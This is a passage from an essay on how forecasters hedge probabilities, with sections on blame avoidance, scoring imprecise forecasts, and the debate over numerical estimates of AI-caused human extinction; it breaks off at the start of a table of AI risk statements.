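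Different tasks may help explain why these findings seem to contradict those of Mandel and Barnes, whose Canadian analysts were accurate and too cautious. The analysts were writing reports on their own region for readers who would remember a mistake, while the officials quickly answered 30 to 40 questions on many subjects. Friedman presents his results as a measure of intuition, not finished analysis. The difficulty of the questions also matters, since people who are 90% sure of everything will look much worse on a hard quiz than on an easy one. The officials' answers are perhaps a better guide to what an expert says when an interviewer suddenly asks her for a probability.

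### Short horizons and answerable questions

Most of these forecasts were unlike forecasts of disasters that may be decades away. The tournament forecasts that Friedman and colleagues analysed were made, on average, 76 days before the question closed. The organisers also needed questions that would resolve clearly, and according to AI Impacts they chose ones for which a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%. These criteria excluded many of the dangers people warn about, which are rare, hard to define or both. The forecasters were volunteers, and 83% of them were men.

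Forecasts of rare events would be hard to score even if tournaments included them. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives a 1% chance to each of a hundred unrelated dangers. There is a 37% chance that none of them happens, and then a rival who had said 0.1% every time would score slightly better, despite having underestimated every danger tenfold.

There is a little evidence from longer periods. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked some of his experts to forecast changes 5, 10 and 25 years ahead, and in 2022 he could score the last of those forecasts. He, Karvetski and others studied two slow-changing subjects, the spread of nuclear weapons and the borders of states. Specialists in nuclear proliferation were better than generalists at predicting which countries would openly acquire nuclear weapons. Specialists in borders had no such advantage, and as the period grew longer, accuracy fell faster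 for borders than for nuclear weapons.

Tetlock and colleagues describe the study as a way to start a conversation. The samples were small, the experts had little time to think, and the measure of expertise was crude. The researchers had also picked subjects on which long-range forecasters had a fair chance of doing well. Still, some people evidently knew something useful about a danger 25 years away, and they had expressed it in numbers that someone could check. In 1997 Tetlock also asked for the probability of nuclear war within 50 and 100 years, and the 100-year forecasts run until 2097.

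## What speakers gain by hedging

Tetlock's experts gave him numerical forecasts anonymously. A public speaker who gives a number risks her reputation on it and often has more to lose than to gain.

### Credit and blame

In *Guessing Games*, a Hidden Brain radio interview, Tetlock described a pundit who sees a "distinct possibility" that Vladimir Putin will move on Estonia next. The pundit can claim to have been right whatever Putin does. Tetlock contrasted him with a forecaster who, a few days before the 2016 US election, gave Hillary Clinton a 70% chance of winning and was much more exposed to embarrassment when she lost.

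The table below shows the same choice for an engineer asked about a dam. The points are invented and represent how much her reputation gains or suffers.

| What she says | The dam fails | The dam holds |
|---|---|---|
| "A 70% chance of failure" | Credit for a clear warning (+4) | Blame for a false alarm (−6) |
| "A 20% chance of failure" | Blame for playing down the danger (−6) | A little credit, since few people notice (+1) |
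| "A serious possibility of failure" | Some credit for having warned (+2) | No blame, since she only called it possible (0) |

Suppose she believes that the chance of failure is 70%. If she says so, she can expect

0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 6 = 1.0

If she says "a serious possibility", she can expect 0.7 × 2 = 1.4. She can also expect more from the vague phrase if she believes the chance is 20% (0.4 rather than −0.4).

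If the forecaster's audience treats any number above 50% as a prediction that the dam will fail, and any number below 50% as a prediction that it will hold, she does best to give a number only when she puts the chance of failure above 75% or below about 11%. Otherwise, she should say "a serious possibility". Her listeners then learn only that she thinks the chance is between about 11% and 75%, which is little more informative than what Kent's board told its readers about Yugoslavia.

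The exact limits depend on the invented points, but vagueness will benefit the speaker over a wide range whenever people blame a miss more than they reward a hit. Tetlock has said that vague pundits are arguably being rational, because they know the world will surprise them and they want to keep their credibility with people who share their beliefs.

### The wrong-side-of-maybe error

The engineer in the table faces so much blame because her audience makes the wrong-side-of-maybe error. They call a single forecast wrong just because it was above 50% and the event did not happen, or below 50% and it did.

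Tetlock's standard example is the US Supreme Court's ruling on Barack Obama's health care law in June 2012. On Intrade, a website where people bet on public events, the odds implied about a 75% chance that the court would strike down the law's requirement to buy health insurance. The court upheld it, and David Leonhardt of the *New York Times* said the market had been wrong. In the Wall Street Journal's *How to Improve the Accuracy of Forecasts* (2015), Tetlock and Gardner replied that the forecast had left a 25% chance of this result, and that nobody can judge a single probabilistic forecast this way.

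On the day of the ruling, HuffPost's *Can we all agree now that there's not so much wisdom* (2012) took a similar view to Leonhardt's. It put the final odds at about 70% and called that "still a relatively sure thing".

The blog post *Leonhardt Blows It* quotes a better argument from Leonhardt. Many betting markets have few traders, and perhaps only a small circle of people knew what the court would do, so the traders had little information to pool. This is a fair reason to distrust the 75%. It would have been equally fair if the court had struck the law down, but hardly anyone would have used it to call the market wrong.

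Yeung (2014), in *Framing effect in evaluation of others' predictions*, measured how often people make the error. He asked 112 Americans to imagine a student's forecast of a football game that University B went on to win. Half read that University A had a 70% chance of winning, and 52% of this group called the forecast wrong. The others read the same forecast stated as a 30% chance for University B, and only 21% called it wrong. In a smaller replication in Beijing, the figures were 32% and 16%. That difference could have been due to chance, but people there also rated the 30% version as more accurate.

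In another experiment, Yeung described a student council vote and asked people to rate a forecast's accuracy from 1 to 7. The average ratings were as follows.

| Forecast | Proposal passed | Proposal failed |
|---|---|---|
| "70% chance that it will pass" | 5.97 | 2.64 |
| "30% chance that it will fail" | 3.79 | 3.74 |

A forecaster who says "70% chance that it will pass" is rated well if it passes and poorly if it fails. If she says "30% chance that it will fail" instead, she gets a middling rating whatever happens, even though she has given a precise number.

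This matters for warnings because they normally name the disaster, and most disasters people warn about have a probability well below 50%. An engineer who says a dam has "a 20% chance of failing" will probably get less blame when it fails than one who says it has "an 80% chance of holding". The payoff table's 6-point penalty is therefore too harsh for the engineer who warns, and fits the one who reassures better.

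People also reward forecasters for picking the right winner when forecasts contain no probabilities. In a study that Naborn (2024) presented, one pundit predicted that Smith would win an election by 9 points and another predicted that Jones would win by 1. Smith won by 3. The pundit who picked Jones was off by 4 points and the one who picked Smith was off by 6, but people preferred the one who picked Smith.

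### Kent on avoidance

In the second half of his 1964 essay, Kent, who had worked on intelligence estimates himself, wrote that analysts make easy estimates without hesitation and seldom have to make impossible ones. Most of their estimates are difficult but possible, and he thought that analysts, like everybody else, hated making these. He thought they therefore fell back, consciously or not, on phrases like "serious possibility", which freed them of responsibility for the estimate or at least distanced them from it.

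He found the same evasion in phrases that have nothing to do with odds. An analyst who writes that something "appears" to be the case doesn't say to whom it appears, so the writers become "everybody or nobody at all". If she writes that the evidence "suggests" an attack, she seldom says which evidence or how strong it is. If she writes that a country is willing "to risk" war, she means that its leaders have estimated how likely war is and how bad it would be, so the judgment seems to be theirs rather than hers.

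Kent also blamed the readers. By convention, analysts could not write that something was impossible to estimate. If they tried, an official might ask what they were paid for, or threaten to take the question to people who knew far less. Analysts who had to answer but didn't want to be proved wrong could use a vague phrase like "distinct possibility".

He did not think anyone could ban such language by decree. He asked only that analysts keep it out of their most important judgments, state those in terms of odds, and make them "unmistakably ours".

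### Whether words protect the speaker

Kent's colleagues shared a common preference for words. *Verbal versus numerical probabilities* (Erev and Cohen, 1990) described a "preference paradox" in which people would rather give probabilities in words but receive them in numbers. Several other teams have found the same. A wish to avoid blame would explain the paradox, but so would laziness, since "fairly likely" takes less thought than 65%. To find out whether words protect a speaker from blame, researchers have to show people a forecast and its outcome, then ask what they think of the forecaster.

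In *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur*, Jenkins, Harris and Lark showed 291 people an expert's forecast of the chance that a lava flow would reach 3.5 kilometres. Some read that this was "unlikely", some that it had a "20% likelihood", and others read both phrases, in one order or the other. Everyone rated how knowledgeable and trustworthy the expert seemed, then did so again after learning that the lava had reached that distance.

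The expert lost credibility in every group, but lost the most after saying "unlikely" and the least after saying "20%". He lost significantly more with "unlikely (20% likelihood)" than with the number alone. In a second experiment, about a flood or a forest fire, a range of 10–30% preserved credibility as well as 20% did. In a third, narrowing the range to 15–25% made no difference.

These results are the opposite of what the payoff table implies. David Mandel, who had scored the Canadian analysts, cited the results as evidence against the belief that intelligence agencies can avoid blame by using words rather than numbers. But Jenkins and colleagues looked only at forecasts that seemed to have failed. Four times in five, an event with a 20% chance does not happen, and the speaker's reputation depends on those occasions too.

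Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, ran two experiments, with 258 and 601 people, about a financial adviser's forecast. The adviser said that a stock was "unlikely" or "likely" to rise substantially, or gave a roughly matching percentage. Participants imagined acting on the forecast and ending up richer or poorer.

When the adviser had given a low probability of the stock rising and it rose, he kept more credibility if he had used a number than if he had said "unlikely", as in the volcano experiment. When the stock didn't rise, he gained more credibility with "unlikely". For high probabilities, the choice between "likely" and a percentage made no difference to his credibility, whether or not the stock rose.

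The two effects of "unlikely" can be combined. In the larger experiment the word cost the adviser about 0.80 standard deviations of credibility, compared with the number, when the event happened, and gained him about 0.46 when it didn't. If the events he calls unlikely happen one time in five, he can expect a net gain from the word of roughly

0.8 × 0.46 − 0.2 × 0.80 ≈ 0.21

So an adviser who cares about average credibility should say "unlikely", while one who fears a single disastrous miss should say "20%". This is only a rough guide, because people in the larger experiment put "unlikely" at 48% on average, far above its usual meaning, and some may have misread the question or answered carelessly.

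Collins and Mandel explain the pattern by the direction of the phrase. Saying that a stock is "unlikely" to soar sounds like advice not to buy it, which is good advice if the stock stays flat and bad advice if it soars. "A 20% chance" gives a weaker hint about what to do, so the adviser gets less credit and less blame. Participants' ratings depended heavily on whether the adviser had seemed to make a clear recommendation that turned out well. Once Collins and Mandel accounted for this, the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which is what a scoring rule measures, made no difference to credibility. They therefore advise experts to give forecasts in numbers and to argue for any advice separately and openly.

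None of these experiments tested the phrases that make it easiest for a speaker to avoid blame. "Likely" and "unlikely" both indicate clearly which outcome the speaker expects, whereas "serious possibility" and "not zero" draw attention to the event without predicting it. Jenkins and colleagues expected that if the event happened, a speaker who had used a positive phrase such as "a chance" would lose about as little credibility as one who had said "20%". If the speaker also lost no credibility when the event didn't happen, the third row of the payoff table would be about right, but that remains a guess.

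Evidence suggests that listeners don't mind advice that expresses uncertainty as a number, though a speaker might also avoid numbers because she fears they do. Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, ran 11 studies with 4,806 people, many of them about sports results. According to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020), some advisers said flatly that the Chicago Cubs would win, and others gave them a 57% chance. Some began with "I am not sure, but". People thought less of advisers who said they were not sure, but they rated the advice with a percentage at least as highly as the flat prediction. When choosing between two advisers, most picked the one who gave uncertain advice. The one kind of uncertain advice that did lower ratings was "probably", when otherwise confident advisers used it.

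In later experiments, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) found that people were generally more willing to adopt an adviser's numerical estimate in place of their own if it came with a confidence interval, a range that shows how far off the estimate might be. Admitting uncertainty in figures therefore seems to do a speaker little harm before the outcome is known. But the advisers in these experiments always gave good advice, and most of the questions were about topics nobody had strong political views on. A speaker who gives a number on television can't count on those conditions, and she also has to worry about what people will say once the outcome is known.

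### Judging the outcome or the process

How much a speaker fears the outcome depends on what her superiors or the public hold her accountable for. Under outcome accountability, they judge her by whether her forecasts proved accurate, while under process accountability, they judge her by how she reached those forecasts, regardless of whether they proved accurate.

Intelligence agencies face a crude form of outcome accountability. In *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, Tetlock and Mellers (2011) point out that governments ask these agencies to predict events that may be unpredictable, then blame them both for missing threats and for raising false alarms. Tetlock and Mellers call the result "accountability ping-pong". American agencies were blamed for failing to prevent the attacks of September 2001, and soon afterwards for reporting weapons in Iraq that did not exist.

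An analyst in this position can change her warnings without learning anything new. Suppose she must either warn of an attack or stay silent, and she puts its chance at q. Let M be the blame for a missed attack and F the blame for a false alarm. She can expect less blame by warning whenever

q > F / (F + M)

If a missed attack brings an analyst nine times as much blame as a false alarm, she will warn whenever she thinks the probability of an attack is above 10%. After an embarrassing false alarm, her superiors may come to treat the two mistakes as equally bad, and she will then warn only above 50%. A reader who sees fewer warnings may think the world has become safer. If she can write "we cannot rule out an attack", she doesn't have to choose between warning and not warning.

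Tetlock and Mellers propose measures of accuracy that separate the probability from the value judgment. The analyst would say 20%, and an official would decide whether 20% was enough to act on. They also want both political parties to agree on the measures in advance, so that neither can accuse the analysts of slanting their estimates. A cautious analyst who is graded over a long series of forecasts with a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, does best by stating the probability she believes. Holding analysts accountable for outcomes therefore discourages vagueness if people score many forecasts together, although it encourages vagueness if they judge one event at a time.

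Under process accountability, reviewers ask only whether a forecaster consulted the right evidence and considered the alternatives. She can safely write "30%", because bad luck won't count against her. But she may also learn to please the reviewers by adding caveats, staying close to the consensus and choosing an approved term. She can then show that she followed every rule, even if none of her forecasts was right.

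Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock reviewed the experiments on this subject in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) and concluded that having to justify a judgment makes people think more carefully only under certain conditions. People must know before they make up their minds that they will have to explain themselves, and they must not know what the audience wants to hear. The audience should also be well informed and care about accuracy and how people reached their judgment. People who know the audience's opinion tend to shift towards it, and those who have already committed themselves tend to look for ways to defend what they said. A public figure on a talk show usually knows what her audience thinks and has often already taken a position, so demanding that she justify herself may only lead her to find better excuses.

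### Coarse messages

A speaker may have reason to be vague even if nobody will check her forecast. Collins and Mandel note that speakers and listeners have somewhat different interests, since the speaker wants people to believe her and the listener wants to know whether to believe her. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel modeled the effects of such a difference in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In their model, one person knows something and sends a message about it to another person, who cannot check the message and decides what to do. The message affects their payoffs only through that decision.

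Suppose the engineer knows the chance that the dam will fail, and the owner thinks every figure from 0% to 100% is equally likely. The owner wants to set his level of precautions, on a scale from 0 to 100, equal to the chance of failure. The engineer wants it set 10 points higher. If the chance is 40%, he wants a level of 40 and she wants 50.

If the owner believed whatever number the forecaster gave him, she would say 50% when she knew the risk was 40%. He can work this out, so he will subtract 10 points. She can work that out too, and will say 60%. He therefore learns nothing from a precise number, even though both of them want him to know roughly how bad the risk is.

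Two vague messages still work if she says "low risk" when the chance is below 30% and "serious risk" when it is above. The owner assumes the average of the band she names, so he sets precautions at 15 for "low risk" and 65 for "serious risk". If the chance is exactly 30%, she wants precautions of 40, which is 25 points from either level, so she has no reason to prefer one phrase. If the chance is a little lower, "low risk" gets her closer to what she wants, and if it is a little higher, "serious risk" does. Because she has no reason to lie, he has no reason to disbelieve her.

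In the model, the more the speaker and listener differ, the less detail she can convey to him. If they differ by 1 point, a stable system can have up to seven messages. The limit falls to three at 5 points and two at 10 points. At 25 points or more, he should ignore her altogether.

In this account the engineer isn't using vagueness to trick the owner, and she gains nothing from it. On average, both would be better off if she could commit to telling the truth, but she can't, because she faces no penalty for saying something false. A public record of her scores would give her a reason to be accurate and him a reason to believe her numbers, if she cared enough about the record and enough of her forecasts resolved.

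### Hedge drift

Hedge drift is the loss of a hedge as people repeat a claim. Suppose the engineer writes that "under the most pessimistic assumptions, the dam could fail within ten years". A newspaper prints the headline "Dam could fail within ten years", and a reader tells a neighbour that the dam is going to fail. The engineer gets the attention of an alarming forecast, but if the dam is still standing in ten years, she can point to her original sentence, which was never wrong.

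A cautious reassurance can lose its qualifications when it is reported. "We have so far found no evidence that the dam is unsafe" may become the headline "Engineers say dam is safe". The owners benefit from the headline, and if the dam fails they can point to the original wording.

Hedges sometimes survive in news coverage. In their review of research on how the public responds to scientific uncertainty, Gustafson and Rice report that press releases with caveats lead to more caveats in the coverage that follows, although journalists sometimes misrepresent the uncertainty. A speaker therefore has some influence over whether her hedge survives if she puts it in the press release and not only deep in the report. She can also ask for a correction. If she regularly corrects people who understate her warning but never those who exaggerate it, she probably doesn't mind the exaggeration.

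A numerical forecast can also lose its conditions when people repeat it. "A 10% chance by 2100 if nobody repairs the dam" may become "a 10% chance". But critics can still compare the repeated figure with the original.

### Self-protection, politeness and honest doubt

Speakers may have innocent reasons for using a phrase that also protects them. Bonnefon and Villejoubert found that many people took a doctor's "possibly" as tact. Writers also soften their claims out of modesty. Kent noticed that analysts felt uncomfortable writing "it is likely" and preferred "we believe it is likely". If "we believe" and "likely" each meant a 75% chance, the longer version would literally imply a probability of only 56%. Kent thought that almost nobody intended this, and that readers should ignore the "we believe".

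He also accepted that some hedges express real doubt. A forecast about a decision that a foreign government had not yet made called for "a decent reticence before the unknowable".

A sentence such as "there may be a problem with the dam" could come from any or several of these motives, and a listener usually can't tell which from the wording. A follow-up question helps more. An engineer who was only being polite will probably give a number in private or when asked to be blunt. One who is truly unsure may refuse to name a single figure, but she can usually offer a range, such as 5% to 40%, or explain what inspection would narrow it. She will also hedge her reassurances about as much as her warnings. An engineer who is protecting herself has reason to avoid any answer that someone could write down and check, including a range, and to become vaguer as the outcome gets closer.

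## The case for leaving a probability vague

Some people refuse to give a number for reasons other than protecting themselves. They may think the evidence doesn't justify one, or that officials would trust it too much. Critics have raised both objections most forcefully against estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction.

### Evidence that fits many probabilities

A forecaster knows that an urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. A second urn also holds 100 balls, all red or black, but she knows only that at least 10 are red and at least 20 are black. If she is asked for the chance of drawing a red ball from each, the answer is 50% for the first urn but could be anything from 10% to 80% for the second.

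She can describe her belief about the second urn with an imprecise probability, which is a range or set of probabilities used when evidence does not single out one number. The case for this has two premises. A forecaster should not claim more than the evidence supports, and evidence can support a range without favouring any value inside it. If both premises are true, she would be claiming something she doesn't know if she answered "45%". A listener who heard "50%" and "45%" would also think she knew roughly as much about one urn as the other.

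A common reply is that her choices will reveal a number anyway. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if the ball from the second urn is red. If she would pay at most $45 for it, she is treating the chance as 45%, whatever she says. A defender of ranges can answer that she might buy the ticket below $10, sell it above $80, and do neither at prices in between.

But people can't avoid every decision. The owners of the dam in the earlier example should strengthen it if the chance of a flood is above 2%. An engineer whose honest range is 1% to 30% hasn't told them what to do, and leaving the dam alone is a choice too. They need a rule, such as preparing for the highest probability in the range or averaging its two ends. Under either rule, they would strengthen the dam. They end up acting on one number, but that number depends partly on their own attitude to risk, which they may not want the engineer to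 decide for them.

Defenders of single numbers also point out that a forecaster can show how little she knows by how readily she revises her estimate. Suppose she treats every possible mix in the second urn as equally likely, which makes the chance of red 45%. Someone then draws five balls from each urn, putting each one back, and all ten are red. She should keep her estimate for the first urn at 50% and raise her estimate for the second to about 69%.

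However, that 69% depends on an assumption that the evidence doesn't support either. She could just as well have assumed that someone tossed a coin to choose the colour of each of the 70 unknown balls. The chance of red would still start at 45%, but after five red draws it would rise only to about 47%. The two assumptions seem equally neutral, and she has no grounds for choosing between them.

She can't solve the problem by allowing every assumption. One possible assumption is that the urn certainly holds only 10 red balls. If she keeps that assumption in her set, the bottom of her range will stay at 10% no matter how many times she draws red. To learn anything, she has to rule out some assumptions, so even a forecaster who uses ranges must make judgments that go beyond her evidence.

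### Why a range is hard to score

Ranges are also hard to score. Suppose the Brier score is extended to cover the forecast "40% to 60%", with a penalty of L whether or not the event happens. The forecast "50%" gets a penalty of 0.25 either way. If L is above 0.25, nobody should report the range, because "50%" scores better whatever happens. If L is exactly 0.25, a forecaster who believes the range gains nothing by reporting it. If L is below 0.25, a forecaster who believes exactly 50% does better by reporting the range instead. No value of L rewards both forecasters for honesty, and using different penalties for the two outcomes doesn't help.

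Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane proved in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities* (2011; fuller version 2012) that the problem is general. When a forecast consists of a lower and an upper probability, no score is strictly proper if it is a single real number, depends only on the forecast and the outcome, and is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the score jump.

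Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, prove a related result under a stricter requirement, that an honest report must score at least as well, on average, as any other report under every probability in the forecaster's range. If a forecaster's honest range is 0% to 100%, it includes both 0% and 100%, so reporting it must score at least as well as any other forecast whether or not the event happens. Someone who believes the probability is 30% could therefore report "0% to 100%" and lose nothing. Reporting 30% can score as well on average only if the two forecasts always get the same score. The same reasoning applies to every other forecast, so the only rule that meets the requirement gives every forecast the same score.

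Philosophers disagree about what to conclude from the 2012 theorem. The philosopher Jim Joyce held that beliefs are rational or not according to how close they come to the truth, and also that a belief can be a set of probabilities. In *Scoring imprecise credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler use a slightly more general version of the theorem to argue that he can't keep both views. Someone who wants a single number can give up the sets, but a defender of ranges can reply that accuracy isn't all that makes a belief reasonable.

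Singh and colleagues avoid their own result by adding randomness. In a simplified version of their scheme, the forecaster reports a range and the scorer picks a random point in it. If the report is "20% to 60%" and the point is a quarter of the way along, the scorer applies the ordinary Brier score to 30%. The forecaster can't replace her range with one convenient number, because she doesn't know which point the scorer will pick. She does best by reporting both ends honestly. In the full scheme, a decision maker acts on the forecast and pays the forecaster a fee plus a share of the benefit.

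The scheme assumes that the forecaster, when she works out which report will bring the highest reward, resolves her own doubt in the same random way as the decision maker. This is a large assumption, since a forecaster who considers only the worst case won't do that.

In *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues (2025) keep an ordinary score, such as Brier's, but consider all the single-number forecasts that a person would find acceptable under it. Suppose she trusts two experts equally, and one says 20% while the other says 70%. If she accepts any forecast that has the best expected score under at least one of those probabilities, she accepts only 20% and 70%. If she rejects a forecast only when another has a better expected score under both, she accepts every forecast from 20% to 70%.

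If she instead wants the best worst case, the Brier score leads her to report the number in her range closest to 50%. With a range of 1% to 30%, she would say 30%. So even an honest forecaster's answer may reveal little about her range unless the questioner knows how she makes decisions. The score also applies to only one number at a time, so it doesn't reward her for listing the others.

A scorer can catch bad ranges without a strictly proper score. If a forecaster gives "10% to 30%" to each of a hundred unrelated events and fifty happen, her range was almost certainly wrong. But "0% to 100%" always passes this check, so the scorer must also consider how narrow the ranges are.

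### Whether numbers mislead officials

Critics of numerical probabilities also worry that an official who reads "a 70% chance" may think analysts have measured something, and may then act more boldly and ask fewer questions than if the analysts had written "probably". Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested such claims in survey experiments with national security professionals, but found that those who received numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions and more open to gathering further information.

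The critics were closer to the truth about the people who make the estimates. When participants estimated probabilities themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident, especially if their estimates were already poor. Friedman and colleagues suggest that training may correct this.

The findings are compatible because they concern different tasks. They suggest that an agency should give its readers numbers but be careful about who produces them. Switching to words wouldn't eliminate the overconfidence, because the NATO officials in Friedman's later survey were also badly overconfident when they used the standard terms. A survey also can't show how officials behave when a real operation and their own careers are at stake.

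Readers may also have little sense of how large a risk is. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor cite Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who called herself an optimist about technology because her p(doom) was only 15%. P(doom) is an informal term for a person's probability that AI causes a catastrophe, often human extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor thought Khan's figure was about a thousand times too high for an optimist, which implies that an optimist's figure should be no more than roughly 0.015%. In their view, experts turn vague fears into numbers that look precise, and policymakers then turn the numbers back into vague fears. The complaint is fair, but people noticed the mismatch only because Khan gave a number.

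### Probabilities of extinction by AI

Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument in their 2024 essay is that a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They say that if a state stops companies from releasing AI models openly because of a probability, someone must be able to explain that probability to the people harmed by the restriction. They know of three ways to do this, and argue that none works for human extinction caused by AI.

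An insurer can use a reference class, a set of similar past cases, such as other drivers in the same city. For human extinction caused by AI, people have suggested using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these shows whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. The blogger titotal adds in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that a trend fitted to deaths caused by AI so far would probably imply a very low chance of extinction, but it would describe today's systems, not the future ones people fear.

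A tested theory can let forecasters estimate the probability of an event without past cases of it. Scientists can estimate the chance of an asteroid impact larger than any people have observed, because they have seen thousands of small impacts and can work out how frequency falls with size. Nobody has a comparable theory for AI, since the main unknowns are how the technology will develop and how people will govern it.

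A forecaster's good record isn't enough reason to trust a number she can't explain if the question is very different from those she has forecast well. If someone who was good at predicting elections announced, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year, nobody should believe her. Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasts of human extinction from AI are about as far from the questions on which forecasters have proved their skill as alien landings are from elections.

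They also argue that a forecaster's track record can't reveal a habit of exaggerating small risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it. The other does the same, except that he never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million danger. The two forecast different events, with probabilities spread evenly from 0% to 100%. For the better forecaster to have a 95% chance of getting the better Brier score, each would need to make about a trillion forecasts. With the logarithmic score, each would need about a hundred million.

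These figures are so large mainly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck can favour either of them. If they answered the same questions, roughly 80,000 forecasts would be enough with the Brier score, and only about 800 of those would be for events with a chance below 1%. Exaggeration of small risks can therefore be detected in principle. But Narayanan and Kapoor's point still holds in practice, because nobody has hundreds of resolved, unrelated questions that resemble AI extinction.

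The estimates vary enormously. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2022 tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade one another. Each group gave the following estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100:

| | Lower quarter of estimates ended at | Middle estimate | Upper quarter of estimates began at |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
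| Superforecasters | close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

Few participants changed their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who think AI is extremely powerful are more likely to study it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting.

Hickman (2024) replied in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities for rare or unique events can help policymakers, alongside other tools such as scenario planning. She worked at Metaculus, a forecasting site, but wrote in a personal capacity. According to a summary of her post, these probabilities also let people track who predicts AI progress accurately. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasts of AI milestones can be useful, and that someone who has predicted several well will probably predict others well, but they deny that this skill carries over to predicting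 extinction. No track record can settle that disagreement, but someone who had repeatedly misjudged how fast AI would advance would be less credible about where it leads.

A reader raised another objection in a comment on the essay. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that restricting AI development was unnecessary and "likely to increase x-risk", meaning the risk of extinction or a similar disaster. The reader asked how they could know that restrictions would raise this risk if nobody can estimate it. Calling something "likely" is a probability judgment even without a number, and it has no better reference class than an estimate of 10% does.

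Narayanan and Kapoor hold that the burden of proof falls on people who want to restrict freedom, who must justify their probabilities, while people who oppose restrictions need not. They could defend the asymmetry by appealing to this political principle. Someone who accepts it can reject a burdensome restriction without saying how high the risk is. Someone who thinks that carrying on as before could itself kill people will not accept that as the default. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that would help across a range of risk estimates, even if the risk proves negligible. The same objector might also ask whether those policies should have to be good enough if the risk is high.

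The argument has since reached a wider audience. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who heads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) drew on Narayanan and Kapoor to call such a figure "a hunch with a percent sign". It also restated the forecast as a chance of extinction by 2030, although Hubinger's decade would end in 2036. Readers could catch the error because Hubinger had given a period.

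It is probably fair to call the figure a hunch, but putting it into words doesn't make it less of one. If the evidence is too weak to support "more than 10%", it is also too weak to support "a serious risk" or "nothing to worry about". The argument is a reason for governments to demand explanations for all such claims, but not for speakers to prefer the vague ones.

### A range, and how far evidence could move it

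A forecaster can admit that her evidence is weak without using vague words. Gregory Lewis (2020), in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, recommends giving a best estimate and saying how resilient it is, meaning how little it would change with more evidence or thought. In his example, a person might give a probability of 50% both to a coin landing heads and to it being before noon in a place she has never heard of. More evidence would hardly change the first estimate, but a few seconds of searching online would move the second close to 0% or 100%.

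One of his examples is a 12% chance that the United Nations will declare a famine in South Sudan within the year. He would expect that estimate to move by six points if he spent another five hours on it. Someone could also guess what better forecasters would say, for instance that the median estimate of a group of superforecasters would almost certainly lie between 0% and 45%. With either addition, the listener can see not to rely on the 12% too heavily. Rounding it to "10%" or "pretty unlikely" would lose information and wouldn't show how unsure he was.

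A statement about an estimate's resilience, or how little it is likely to change with new evidence, must be consistent with the estimate itself. A forecaster can put the chance of famine at 12% and think new evidence is equally likely to move it to 18% or 6%, because those average to 12%. But if she expects the evidence to move it to 18%, she should already have raised her estimate.

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, wants experts to describe their evidence as well as their probability. He imagines a person who has seen three faces of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. She might put the chance of rolling a star at one in three by assuming the hidden faces are like the visible ones. But she knows of only one star among the six faces, so the evidence for a star supports just 17%. Since only two faces are definitely blank, up to four could have stars, which would make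 the chance 67%.

Lohn shows that "a 25% chance of catastrophe" can likewise hide very different states of knowledge. Two experts may both give this figure because a quarter of their evidence points to catastrophe, even though one has complete evidence and the other has almost none. He advises policymakers to keep asking for the probability, but also to ask how strong the evidence is on each side.

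Experts' answers are hard to combine under Lohn's method. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If the remaining percentage for each represents ignorance, his calculation supports a catastrophe to a combined degree of 32%. If it represents certainty against a catastrophe, one standard rule gives about 4%. Lohn admits that different rules can produce strange and varied results, and that experts may be no better at judging the strength of evidence than at judging probabilities. His two extra questions are useful even without the arithmetic, because the answers show whether experts disagree about the case for a catastrophe, the case against it, or how much anyone knows.

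In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates gave a best estimate of about 1.6% for a catastrophe from out-of-control AI, but preferred to show the whole spread because averages can mislead when uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude. Suppose a forecaster gives equal weight to a risk of 0.1% and a risk of 20%. Her average is about 10%, which matches neither possibility. The average is still the right figure for deciding now whether a precaution is worthwhile. The spread also shows that research to find out which possibility is true could be very valuable.

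An exact range differs from a vague word, even though both express doubt. A speaker who says "between 1% and 30%" admits that she knows little, but she has ruled out 0.1% and 50%, so her claim has content by Popper's standard. Readers can check that her range includes the AI experts' median estimate in the 2022 tournament, 3%, and excludes the superforecasters' 0.38%.

A forecaster who gives a range should explain what it means. It could contain all the probabilities she thinks the evidence allows, or it could be where she expects her estimate to be after another year of research. The second kind can be checked even when the forecast is about human extinction. If she says 10% today and expects to be between 5% and 20% in a year, people can ask her again then. If her estimate has jumped to 60%, she was wrong about how much she knew.

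## The wording of AI risk statements

A reader can ask four questions about any statement on AI risk: what event, by when, how likely and on what condition? The table below applies them to statements by executives, researchers and a company, some meant to warn and some to reassure.

| Speaker | Event | By when | How likely | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
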